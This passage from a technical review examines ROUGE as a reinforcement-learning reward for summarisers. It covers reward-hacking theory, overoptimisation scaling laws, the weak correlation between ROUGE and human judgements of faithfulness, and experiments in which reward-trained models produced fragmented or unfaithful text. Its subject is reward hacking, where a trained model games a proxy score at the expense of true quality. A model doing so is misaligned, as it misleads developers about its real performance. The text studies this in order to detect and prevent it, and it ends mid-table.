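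The theorem applies to text generators, since a length limit makes the number of possible outputs finite and training can shift their probabilities continuously. ROUGE is hackable with respect to faithfulness, because a policy that writes only "the court granted the appeal on monday" scores higher than one that writes only the faithful paraphrase. But the theorem is too strict for choosing between rewards. Even a perfect faithfulness score would be hackable with respect to overall quality, because a policy could satisfy it by copying the article's first sentence. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition arguably too strict. It counts pairs of policies that training may never come near, and they stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

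### A bound based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues use a weaker and more practical definition. A usable proxy correlates positively with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, such as the starting model. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. By this definition, the reward in the three-summary example is hackable, since the policy with the highest reward always writes C. At a $\beta$ of 0.4, the policy is past its peak but still more faithful than the starting model, so this would not count as reward hacking.

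Their main theorem limits the damage. Let $\rho$ be the correlation under the base policy, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each reward under that policy, and $\Delta$ the change in each reward's average after training. For a generator that produces one complete response per prompt, the theorem gives

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1 - \rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1$$

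The bound assumes that $\rho$ is positive and that the new policy never writes anything the base policy could not. It comes from splitting the standardised proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder with variance $1 - \rho^2$. A policy at a distance $\chi^2$ from the base policy can raise the average of a quantity with variance $v$ by at most $\sqrt{v\chi^2}$. In the worst case, training raises the remainder by this maximum, so the bound subtracts $\sqrt{(1 - \rho^2)\chi^2}$.

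In the three-summary example, the bound is quite tight for mild optimisation. At $\beta = 0.5$ it guarantees that at least 54% of outputs are faithful, and the actual figure is 55%. At $\beta = 0.25$ it guarantees 46%, which is almost exact. At $\beta = 0.1$ the guaranteed share is below zero, so the bound is useless.

The guarantee is also harder to obtain when the correlation is weak. At a given distance $\chi^2$, the proxy can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if the policy achieves more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of that maximum. This fraction is 88% for a correlation of 0.47 and 98% for a correlation of 0.2. A very small step along the tilting formula comes close enough to the maximum, but a larger one usually doesn't.

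Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that training should penalise $\chi^2$ instead of KL divergence, because $\chi^2$ grows much faster as rare outputs become common. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, C is about nine times as probable as it was at the start. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio, while $\chi^2$ depends on the ratio itself. They tested this on a language model, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a $\chi^2$ penalty to 16.94. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the KL result's variation of 0.27 between runs. Both results also use the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, and a designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess that weight.

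### Measurements on learned rewards

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall concern learned reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

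The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and fitted constants $a$ and $b$ for each setting, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is better evidence than a good fit alone.

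Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its relation to the gold score weakens. For instance, a proxy trained on ordinary answers, where longer ones tend to be better, may then reward extremely long ones. Random noise in the proxy could not have caused the fall, because if the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, though by less than without the noise. They also found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model. It acted like early stopping, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

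*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. $K$ should therefore grow with $\log M$, because a smaller budget leaves information in the data unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation. When they varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold score of their smallest proxy, though plain $\log M$ did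 almost as well. They tested this with best-of-$n$ sampling and a numerical version of the tilting formula, and did not train any policies.

### Which premises hold for ROUGE

More comparisons can reduce the errors of a learned reward, which come partly from training on too few of them. They would not reduce ROUGE's errors, because ROUGE is a fixed formula.

ROUGE's fixed range does offer some protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large ones are not very rare, a policy can obtain an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and gaining nothing in true quality. This cannot happen with ROUGE, because it lies between 0 and 1. The paper also proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality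 without limit. This second result does not apply to ROUGE, because its errors are not independent of true quality. For example, ROUGE overrates C precisely because C is a near-copy with a false name.

The covariance rule applies to summaries of the same article, because the policy has no control over which articles it is given. If simple articles tend to receive summaries with both high ROUGE and few errors, a correlation measured across articles will be positive even when ROUGE doesn't distinguish faithful from unfaithful summaries of the same article. Training on ROUGE might then fail to reduce errors even at the first step.

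The three-summary example leaves out a summary. If C is a near-copy of the reference with a wrong name, there must also be a summary D with the right name, and D has a reward of 1. If C and D each start with a probability of 0.05, the faithful share at a $\beta$ of 0.1 is 74%, compared with 8% without D, and it approaches 100% as $\beta$ falls further. Optimising ROUGE can therefore correct an error if the starting model already writes the correct version reasonably often and that version scores higher.

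If D is very rare, the faithful share changes direction twice as $\beta$ falls. With a starting probability of 0.0001 for D (and 0.1 for C again), it rises from 50% to 56%, falls to about 1% at a $\beta$ of 0.04, and is back at 96% at 0.01. This is a counterexample to a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) that under best-of-$n$ sampling or exponential tilting, any bounded true reward either moves in one direction as optimisation increases or turns exactly once. The theorem would need a further condition, for example that true quality rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases. The paper's single "hacking threshold" is still a reasonable description of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

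ROUGE is most dangerous as a reward when the correct version scores no higher than an incorrect one. This can happen when the human writer left out a true detail, or when a faithful paraphrase shares few words with the reference. It can also happen when the reference contains a detail that is not in the article, such as the year in the BBC summary, because even the version that matches the reference is then unfaithful to the article. In all these cases, more optimisation makes matters worse, because it does not lead the model back to the correct version.

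### How much optimisation is safe

A very small KL divergence guarantees a small change in the share of faithful summaries, because Pinsker's inequality limits that change to $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$. But the divergence adds up over tokens. A 60-token summary with a divergence of 0.01 per token has a total of 0.6, which allows a change of up to 55 percentage points.

A published $\beta$ is also a poor guide, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. For four summaries with ROUGE scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, that deviation is about 0.07, so the coefficient of 0.04 in the DeepSeekMath run would correspond to a $\beta$ of roughly 0.003 in the tilting formula. At that value, the optimal policy produces the top-scoring output almost every time. A policy trained this way on ROUGE would therefore avoid over-optimisation mainly because training stopped long before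 the optimum.

In the simulated decision problems of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a cautious rule for stopping training early prevented the fall in true reward every time, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment. An alternative for a summariser is to check samples for faithfulness during training and stop when it declines, which requires a measure other than ROUGE.

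Such checks are hard to replace with calculation, because the tilting formula requires the starting probabilities of outputs such as C and D, and ordinary samples give little information about the rare ones. In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) note that nobody can predict the final effect of a KL penalty before training. They trained a model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, and small changes in $\beta$ altered its behaviour drastically. Without a penalty, the model received a nearly perfect reward for text that a judge model rated close to zero for naturalness.

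The formula also describes only where training would end, and how training gets there can matter. Some training runs periodically reset the KL penalty, replacing the starting model with the current policy. Five rounds at a $\beta$ of 0.5 then have the same optimum as a single round at 0.1. In the three-summary example, this lowers the share of faithful outputs from 55% to 8%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a lower $\beta$ on a learned reward. The proxy reward behaved as the formula predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets.

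## Studies comparing ROUGE with human judgements of faithfulness and factuality

Most studies comparing ROUGE with human judgements of accuracy use the same method. People judge whether the source supports each summary, and the researchers correlate these judgements with the summaries' ROUGE scores. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relation is to a straight line, and Spearman's applies the same calculation to ranks. Kendall's is the share of pairs of summaries that both measures put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. All three range from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that one measure is of little use for predicting the other.

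### Single summaries and system averages

Researchers can correlate ROUGE with human judgements over single summaries, or first average each system's scores over many articles and correlate the averages. These two methods can produce very different correlations from the same data. Suppose systems differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and ROUGE and the judges both measure this quality with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points per summary. Over single summaries, each measure has a variance of 1 + 25, of which the two share only 1, so the correlation is 1/26, or 0.04. Averaging over 100 articles cuts the error variance from 25 to 0.25, and the correlation rises to 1/1.25, or 0.80.

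Lin and Hovy's high correlations came from system averages, so they say little about single summaries, which are what a reward scores. Even the correlation over single summaries isn't quite what a reward needs, because it mixes summaries of different articles. For a reward $r$, faithfulness $F$ and source text $x$,

$$\text{Cov}(r, F) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{Cov}(r, F \mid x)\right] + \text{Cov}_x\left(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[F \mid x]\right)$$

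Training can act only on the first term on the right, which compares summaries of the same article. The second term reflects differences between articles. It can make ROUGE look more closely related to accuracy than it is within articles, for example when simple articles get both high ROUGE and few errors. But some references are easier to match than others for reasons unrelated to accuracy. This adds variation to ROUGE without adding covariance, and can hide a real relation within articles.

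### Hallucinations in BBC summaries

The most detailed of these studies is *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. It used XSum, the collection of BBC articles whose opening sentences serve as references. For each of 500 articles, three trained annotators read five one-sentence summaries, four by machines and one by the journalist, and marked every passage that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word in common. The annotators then checked the machine summaries that contained marked passages against the article, Wikipedia and Google to see whether those summaries were true anyway.

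| Writer of the summary | ROUGE-1 | Hallucinated | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen (recurrent network that can copy words) | 0.30 | 75.3% | 19.9% | 63.3% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S (convolutional network) | 0.31 | 78.5% | 17.7% | 71.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S (Transformer) | 0.32 | 79.3% | 19.1% | 68.1% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S (Transformer pretrained on other text) | 0.38 | 73.1% | 16.9% | 64.1% | 34.7% |
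| Journalist (the reference) | – | 76.9% | 7.4% | 73.1% | not checked |

The journalists added unsupported details about as often as the models did, but their additions were presumably true, since they knew the story. The models' additions were mostly not true. Even for BertS2S, the annotators agreed that only about one in ten hallucinated summaries was true. This count is conservative because all three annotators had to agree.

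A policy that reproduced every reference word for word would get a perfect ROUGE score, but only 23.1% of its summaries would be faithful (last row), about the same as the average for the four machine systems (23.5%). So on this collection, any tendency for faithfulness to rise with ROUGE among ordinary machine summaries can't continue up to a perfect score. The policy would still misrepresent the article less often than the machine systems do, because intrinsic hallucinations are much rarer in the references.

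ROUGE correlated weakly with human judgements of the machine summaries. The Spearman correlation with faithfulness was 0.197 for ROUGE-1 and 0.162 for both ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The correlation with factuality was 0.125 for ROUGE-1, 0.095 for ROUGE-2 and 0.113 for ROUGE-L. BERTScore did no better than ROUGE-1. An entailment classifier, which estimates whether the summary follows from the article, reached 0.431 for faithfulness and 0.264 for factuality. Koto, Baldwin and Lau (2020), in *FFCI*, recomputed the faithfulness correlations from the 2,000 machine summaries and closely reproduced them, with 0.199 for ROUGE-1 and 0.161 for ROUGE-2.

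A coefficient of 0.197 is easier to interpret as a success rate. Assume that faithfulness is a plain yes or no, that a share $p$ of the summaries is faithful, and that $A$ is the chance that a random faithful summary has a higher score than a random unfaithful one. Spearman's coefficient then works out as

$$\rho_s = \sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}\,\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $p$ at 0.235, a coefficient of 0.197 gives an $A$ of 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The entailment classifier would be right 79% of the time. However, these pairs usually come from different articles, while training compares outputs for the same article.

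The system averages look more favourable to ROUGE, because BertS2S had both the highest ROUGE and the most faithful summaries. But among the other three systems, those with higher ROUGE-1 had a smaller share of faithful summaries, though their ROUGE scores did not differ significantly. The Pearson correlation between average ROUGE-1 and the faithful share, calculated from the table, is 0.64, and the Spearman correlation is 0.20, but four systems are too few for either figure to be reliable. Pretraining probably improved both wording and accuracy in BertS2S, in which case its results don't show that more overlap brings more accuracy.

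### Copying and paraphrase

ROUGE correlates somewhat better with human judgements of factual consistency on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries stay closer to the article's wording, than on XSum. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) had three crowd workers judge each sentence of 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries from one system and 239 XSum summaries from another, and took the majority judgement. The Pearson correlation between ROUGE-1 and these judgements, multiplied by 100, was 28.7 on CNN/DailyMail and 13.2 on XSum.

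The XSum figure of 13.2 is low even though the set-up favoured ROUGE. XSum references often contain facts, such as first names, that are missing from the rest of the article, which made errors hard to judge. Wang and colleagues therefore put the reference sentence back at the top of the article that workers saw. Any detail that matched the reference then counted as supported, whereas the annotators of the BBC study would have marked many such details as hallucinations. With 239 summaries, the 95% confidence interval for the XSum figure runs from about 1 to 25, and the values for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L (both about 9) cannot be distinguished from zero.

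*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) reports the same pattern for single sentences from several systems. The Pearson correlation between ROUGE-1 and faithfulness was 0.153 over 748 CNN/DailyMail sentences and 0.054 over 286 XSum sentences, and the XSum correlation was not statistically significant. The difference between the two collections is not significant in either study, but both studies found a higher correlation on CNN/DailyMail.

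A likely reason is that CNN/DailyMail references reuse more of the article's wording than XSum references do. Durmus and colleagues found that 12% of the words in CNN/DailyMail references never occur in the article, compared with 39% for XSum. A system that copies from the article will therefore often match a CNN/DailyMail reference, and what it copies is usually faithful. On XSum, a summary has to match wording that isn't in the source. Systems trained on each dataset adopt its style. One pointer-generator network, similar to PtGen, copied 35% of its CNN/DailyMail sentences whole and none of its XSum sentences. Judges rated an average of 70% of its remaining CNN/DailyMail sentences as faithful, compared with 40% for XSum.

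Durmus and colleagues excluded sentences that a system had copied whole or cut directly from a source sentence, because these are almost always faithful. This may be why their correlation on CNN/DailyMail is about half that of Wang and colleagues, who included copied sentences. If so, part of ROUGE's correlation with human judgements on CNN/DailyMail comes from scoring copied sentences higher than rewritten ones, and a policy could increase its reward by copying more.

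But a sentence can be unfaithful even when its words are copied from the article. One CNN/DailyMail article reports that the world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898, has died a few weeks after her 117th birthday. The generated sentence states that she "has died on March 5, 1898". Every content word is in the article, and the only error is that her birth date is given as the date of her death.

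### Which text the judges compare

Koto and colleagues' reanalysis of the BBC data found that ROUGE-1 correlates better with faithfulness when it compares a summary with sentences from the article instead of the reference. They averaged each summary's scores against its two best-matching source sentences, which raised the correlation from 0.199 to 0.361. With BERTScore, the correlation reached 0.476 after they searched 19 language models for the best internal layer to use. They chose the number of source sentences and the layer using the same data on which they report results, so the correlations would probably be somewhat lower on new data.

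The correlation with human judgements also depends on how ROUGE is computed against the source. Durmus and colleagues averaged it over all the source sentences and got correlations of 0.12 for CNN/DailyMail and slightly below zero for XSum, no better than with the reference summary. A long article contains many sentences unrelated to a given summary sentence, and including them in the average may obscure the few that matter. This explanation is uncertain, though, because they report that using only the best-matching sentence worked less well on their data.

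ROUGE correlates much better with human ratings when judges also use the reference. Koto and colleagues had people rate 540 summaries for how much of their content was in the reference and how much of the reference's content they covered. ROUGE-1 correlated with these ratings at 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the collection and the system. ROUGE was designed to measure this overlap, and it still does so reasonably well on neural summaries. When Kryściński and colleagues instead asked judges to rate how well a summary selected the important content of the article, the correlation with ROUGE-1 was only 0.07.

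Kryściński and colleagues studied 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, each summarised by 13 systems, with five judges per summary. The Pearson correlation between ROUGE-1 and consistency with the article was 0.08. It fell to 0.02 with five references and 0.03 with ten. They found this surprising, but extra references make ROUGE a better measure of what human writers include, not necessarily of whether a statement is true.

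They also compared how ROUGE and the judges ranked the systems, and the Kendall coefficient for consistency was 0.27. Each coefficient is probably an average of many comparisons, one for each article, rather than a single comparison based on system averages. The study had only three extractive systems, and a single comparison of two rankings of three items can give only −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1 if there are no ties, but the coefficients for the extractive systems lie between 0.34 and 0.49.

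If so, this result is the most relevant to using ROUGE as a reward, because it compares summaries of the same article. A Kendall coefficient of 0.27 means that ROUGE-1 ranked about 64% of pairs in the same order as the judges, ignoring ties. By the covariance rule for KL-penalised training, a positive relation within articles implies that the first small amount of training on ROUGE should improve faithfulness. But the 13 summaries of each article came from different systems. Training compares several outputs from the same policy, which are likely to resemble each other more, and ROUGE may be worse at ranking those.

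### Long documents and clinical trials

On long documents, by contrast, Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) found no significant correlation between ROUGE-1 and factual consistency. In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, they trained 12 variants of two pretrained summarisers, BART and PEGASUS, on each of two collections: scientific papers from arXiv, and reports by US government bodies (GovReport). Three annotators checked 204 summaries from each collection and recorded the share of sentences that were consistent with the source. The Pearson correlation between ROUGE-1 and this share was −0.08 for the papers and −0.12 for the government reports. Errors were common enough for a correlation to show up, since 35% of the paper summaries and 81% of the report summaries contained at least one.

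ROUGE-1 had correlations of 0.29 and 0.53 with relevance, which the annotators judged by how many of the reference's main ideas a summary contained. Koh and colleagues found ROUGE-1 to be the best available measure of relevance. A long summary has room for most of the reference's main ideas and several mistakes, so it can easily be relevant but factually inaccurate.

A study of medical evidence suggests that agreement with the reference is not a sufficient explanation either. In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) trained BART to summarise the clinical trials on a medical question, using the conclusions of 4,528 expert reviews from the Cochrane collaboration as references. Doctors then rated whether each generated summary agreed with the expert conclusion. This should have favoured ROUGE, which used the same references. Yet ROUGE-L was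 nearly the same for all five versions of the system, between 0.265 and 0.269, even though some were modestly more accurate than others. The more accurate versions marked key findings in the input or gave priority to large, reliable trials.

In one of their examples, the experts concluded that inhaled antibiotics "probably" improve lung function in cystic fibrosis, and that the size of the benefit could not be estimated. The generated summary stays on topic but says inhaled antibiotics are effective against the lung infection. Under ROUGE, omitting "probably" reduces the number of matching words by one, the same as omitting "the".

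The table lists correlations between ROUGE and human judgements of faithfulness, except in the second row, where humans judged factuality. All values are on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Study | Texts | Unit | Coefficient | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* | XSum | summary | Spearman | 0.197 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Same study, factuality | XSum | summary | Spearman | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.113 |
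| Wang and colleagues | CNN/DailyMail | summary | Pearson | 0.287 | 0.177 | 0.241 |
| Wang and colleagues | XSum | summary | Pearson | 0.132 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| Durmus and colleagues | CNN/DailyMail | sentence | Pearson | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.133 |
| Durmus and colleagues | XSum | sentence | Pearson | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.046 |
| Kryściński and colleagues | CNN/DailyMail | summary | Pearson | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
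| Kryściński and colleagues | CNN/DailyMail | ranking of systems | Kendall | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Koh and colleagues | arXiv papers | summary | Pearson | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Koh and colleagues | GovReport | summary | Pearson | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

No value reaches 0.3. ROUGE-2, which takes some account of word order, is no better than ROUGE-1 in most rows, and ROUGE-L isn't either.

### Measures that check the source

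Most of these studies also tested measures designed to detect unsupported content, and the best of them usually beat ROUGE by a wide margin. QAGS, developed by Wang and colleagues, generates questions from the summary, answers each one from both the summary and the article, and compares the answers. Its correlation with consistency was 0.545 on CNN/DailyMail, about twice that of ROUGE-1, but only 0.175 on XSum. FEQA, a similar measure by Durmus and colleagues, reached 0.320 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.263 on XSum. On the long documents, the best single measure was a version of BARTScore, which scores a summary using the probability assigned to it by a summariser trained on the same collection. Its correlation was 0.32 for the papers and 0.51 for the government reports.

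The ranking of these measures changes from study to study. Entailment had by far the highest correlation in the BBC study, but Durmus and colleagues tested a different entailment classifier and found no significant correlation on either news collection (0.03 and −0.06). They suggest that such classifiers rely on word overlap between the article and the summary, and so miss errors in sentences that reuse the article's words. On long documents, the result depended on how the entailment measure worked. One that judged the summary as a whole had correlations of −0.08 and −0.14, neither significant, though it could read only a selection of sentences from each document. SummaC, which checks entailment sentence by sentence, reached 0.32 and 0.39. FEQA, the best measure in its own study, had no significant correlation on long documents. Anyone who replaces ROUGE with one of these measures as a reward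 would first need to test it on the kind of text they plan to use.

The BBC study used its entailment classifier to select, for each article, whichever of the four machine summaries it scored as most likely to follow from the article. Of the selected summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S, the best single system. Their ROUGE-1 was lower, at 0.36 compared with 0.38. The share of faithful summaries can therefore rise while ROUGE falls, even if the two are positively correlated.

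### Noisy judges and rare errors

Human judgements contain errors, which lower their correlation with metrics such as ROUGE. Kryściński and colleagues cite work by Owczarzak and others in which inconsistent judges hardly affected the ranking of systems but weakened correlations over single summaries. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between their crowd workers at 0.51 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 for XSum, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

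A standard correction for noise in the judgements divides the observed correlation by the square root of their reliability. If the agreement figures stand for the reliability of one worker, three workers together have a reliability of about 0.76 and 0.61. The correction then raises the correlations for ROUGE-1 from 0.29 and 0.13 to about 0.33 and 0.17. Noise of this size doesn't change the conclusion. For the true correlation on XSum to be 0.5, the reliability would have to be as low as 0.07. The trained annotators in the BBC study had an agreement of about 0.7 on which words were hallucinated, so noise explains even less there.

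Kryściński and colleagues' ratings are harder to trust. Almost all extractive summaries should be consistent with the article, so differences in their consistency ratings must be mostly noise. The correlations of ROUGE-1 with relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence were also nearly identical, between 0.06 and 0.08, so the judges may have based all four ratings on one general impression. In a separate manual check of 200 summaries from abstractive systems, Kryściński and colleagues found factual errors in 30%, so there were real differences in consistency that careful judges could have found.

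A narrow range of quality also lowers correlations. The 13 systems in that study had almost the same average ROUGE-1. Wang and colleagues used one system per collection, which removes differences between systems. That is closer to training, where all outputs come from one policy, but having only one summary per article makes it impossible to separate differences within articles from differences between them.

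When few summaries contain errors, even a perfect measure cannot reach a high Spearman coefficient. A measure that always scores faithful summaries above unfaithful ones has an $A$ of 1, so the highest possible coefficient is $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. This maximum is 0.73 for the BBC summaries, but only 0.24 for a newer system that makes an error in 2% of its summaries. For that system, a correlation of 0.2 would be excellent, although it was poor in 2020. Coefficients from systems with different error rates are therefore not comparable, and a success rate such as $A$ would be more useful to report.

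### Newer systems and large language models

The newest systems that annotators judged in these studies were variants of BART and PEGASUS, which are much weaker than current large language models. Koto and colleagues used their own automatic faithfulness score to evaluate summarisers published between 2017 and 2020. On XSum, average ROUGE-1 rose from 0.30 for a pointer-generator network to 0.47 for PEGASUS, while the faithfulness score rose only from 85.2 to 86.5. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 rose from 0.36 to 0.44 between the same two systems, while the faithfulness score fell from 90.9 to 89.9. Large gains in ROUGE came with almost no change in faithfulness, although the faithfulness score is an imperfect measure.

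The same comparison includes a program that copies the first sentence of each XSum article. It had the highest faithfulness score, 90.3, and by far the lowest ROUGE-1, 0.16.

Large language models often answer in full sentences, which creates a further difficulty for ROUGE. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the correct answer "Canberra" matches one word and has a ROUGE-1 of 2/7, or 0.29. The wrong answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" matches five words and scores 10/12, or 0.83. If the reference were just "Canberra", the full correct sentence would also score only 0.29. For short factual questions, ROUGE can depend more on an answer's format than on whether it is right. A correlation measured on one-sentence news summaries doesn't carry over to such answers.

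References written by strong models in the same style as the output would reduce this problem. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agrees fairly well with chatbot users' preferences when the references are good. However, users can prefer an answer that contains an error they haven't noticed.

### From correlation to optimisation

None of these studies measured correlations on text from a policy trained to raise ROUGE. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees very little when the correlation is 0.2 or less, and nothing when it is negative. Training on ROUGE could still help in such cases, but these studies don't show that it will.

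Koh and colleagues raised ROUGE on purpose, though without reinforcement learning. Their summarisers could read only part of a long document. In half of the variants, they used the reference summary to pick the source sentences that would give the highest ROUGE-2, and let the summariser read only those. With an input limit of 1,000 tokens, this increased BART's ROUGE-1 from 0.44 to 0.50 for the scientific papers and from 0.57 to 0.63 for the government reports. The annotators generally found the resulting summaries more relevant but often less consistent with the source, a problem that the ROUGE scores did not reveal. Koh and colleagues think the selected sentences read incoherently out of context and that the summarisers linked them wrongly, so the extra errors may come from the disjointed input rather than from optimising for ROUGE itself.

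## Experiments in which training on overlap scores made text worse

Koh and colleagues raised ROUGE by changing what a summariser could read. Other researchers used reinforcement learning to train text generators on an overlap score, and most then measured the readability, repetition or overall quality of the output. Only the experiments on image captions counted unsupported content, which is a separate outcome because how well a text reads doesn't determine whether it is accurate.

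### Readability of news summaries

Paulus and colleagues trained one summariser, a recurrent network that could choose a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article, in three ways on CNN/Daily Mail. They began with next-token training. Starting from the best resulting model, they trained one version with ROUGE-L as the only reward, using the self-critical method, and another on a mixture of that reward and the next-token loss.

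Crowd workers then rated summaries of 100 test articles on a scale of 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well a summary captured the article's important parts. Five workers rated each summary without knowing which version had produced it. The table gives ROUGE scores multiplied by 100.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
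| Next-token loss | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the lowest human ratings. Its readability rating was 2.58 points, or more than a third, below that of the next-token version. Its relevance rating was only 0.82 points lower, but this is more surprising because ROUGE usually correlates better with relevance than with other qualities. Perhaps the workers gave little credit for relevant words in broken sentences. The mixed version had the highest ratings for both qualities, but it beat the next-token version by only about 0.3 points, and Paulus and colleagues give no margins of error.

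One of Paulus and colleagues' sample articles is about Jenson Button, a racing driver who failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The reward-only summary opens with two good sentences copied from the article, then breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races", and ends with the words "In" and "And". It still scores 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the next-token summary and 44.0 for the mixed one. The reference includes a sentence about Hamilton finishing ahead of his team-mate Nico Rosberg, and the fragments share many of its words. They report that short, truncated sentences near the end were the most common readability problem in the reward-only model's summaries.

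The threshold for guessed words, half the current score, may explain why such fragments raise the score. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, adding a word to the end raises the expected score if the word has more than about a 20% chance of extending the common subsequence. A common word or a prominent name can have that chance even if it isn't part of a sentence.

Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly. The threshold fits this result too. With an average ROUGE-2 of about 0.15, a new word pair needs only a 7.5% chance of matching, so continuing nearly always raises the expected score. This explanation comes from the formula, and the experiment did not test it.

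The next-token loss discourages fragments because human summaries contain few of them. Its weight in the mixture was 0.0016, and the reward's was 0.9984, but the two losses differ in size, so these weights don't show how much each contributed. The mixed version kept all of the gain in ROUGE-2, 55% of the gain in ROUGE-1 and 39% of that in ROUGE-L. On a second collection, made up of *New York Times* articles, a mixture kept 94% of the gain in ROUGE-1, but Paulus and colleagues report no human ratings for those summaries.

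They didn't ask the workers whether the summaries were true. In the Button example, all three versions contained errors. The reward-only summary follows a fragment about Button with "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain", although Button never started the race. The next-token summary places Button in Azerbaijan, where Formula One had yet to race, and in the mixed summary he is someone's team-mate for 11 races in Bahrain. Mixing the two objectives fixed the grammar of this summary but not its facts. One article is not enough to tell whether the reward made such errors more or less common.

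### Repetition

Jin and Gildea (2022), in *Rewarding Semantic Similarity under Optimized Alignments for AMR-to-Text Generation*, examined a weakness of BERTScore that could encourage repetition. BERTScore lets any number of output words match the same reference word, whereas BLEU and ROUGE cap the credit for repeated words. If an output reproduces a ten-word reference and then repeats one of its words, ROUGE-1 falls from 1 to 20/21, or about 0.95. BERTScore stays at 1, if we ignore the extra word's effect on the other words' vectors.

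To test the effect on training, Jin and Gildea used a small, 60-million-parameter version of T5, a pretrained language model. They trained it on about 36,000 examples to turn graphs that represent the meaning of a sentence back into sentences. The control used only the next-token loss. The other versions combined that loss, weighted at 0.7, with a reward weighted at 0.3.

| Reward | BLEU | BLEURT |
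|---|---|---|
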